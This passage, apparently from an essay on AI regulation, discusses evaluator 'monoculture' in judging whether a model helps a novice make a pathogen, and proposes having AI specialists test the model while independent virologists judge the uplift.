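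In AI, a shared view might favour strictness rather than leniency. If evaluators and developers' staff form a "monoculture", as Kalkar and colleagues fear, they might all exaggerate the danger from pathogens, or all underestimate it. Changing who pays them would not make them disagree.

The regulator could do more by dividing the question in two. AI specialists could find out what the model tells a novice, and virologists could judge how much closer that information brings her to making a pathogen. Many virologists have never worked for an AI developer, so the regulator could choose its voters from a much larger group and hear the twelve AI specialists as witnesses. The voters would still depend on the specialists to test the model. If the specialists failed to draw out its most dangerous answers, even an unbiased panel could conclude that it was safe.
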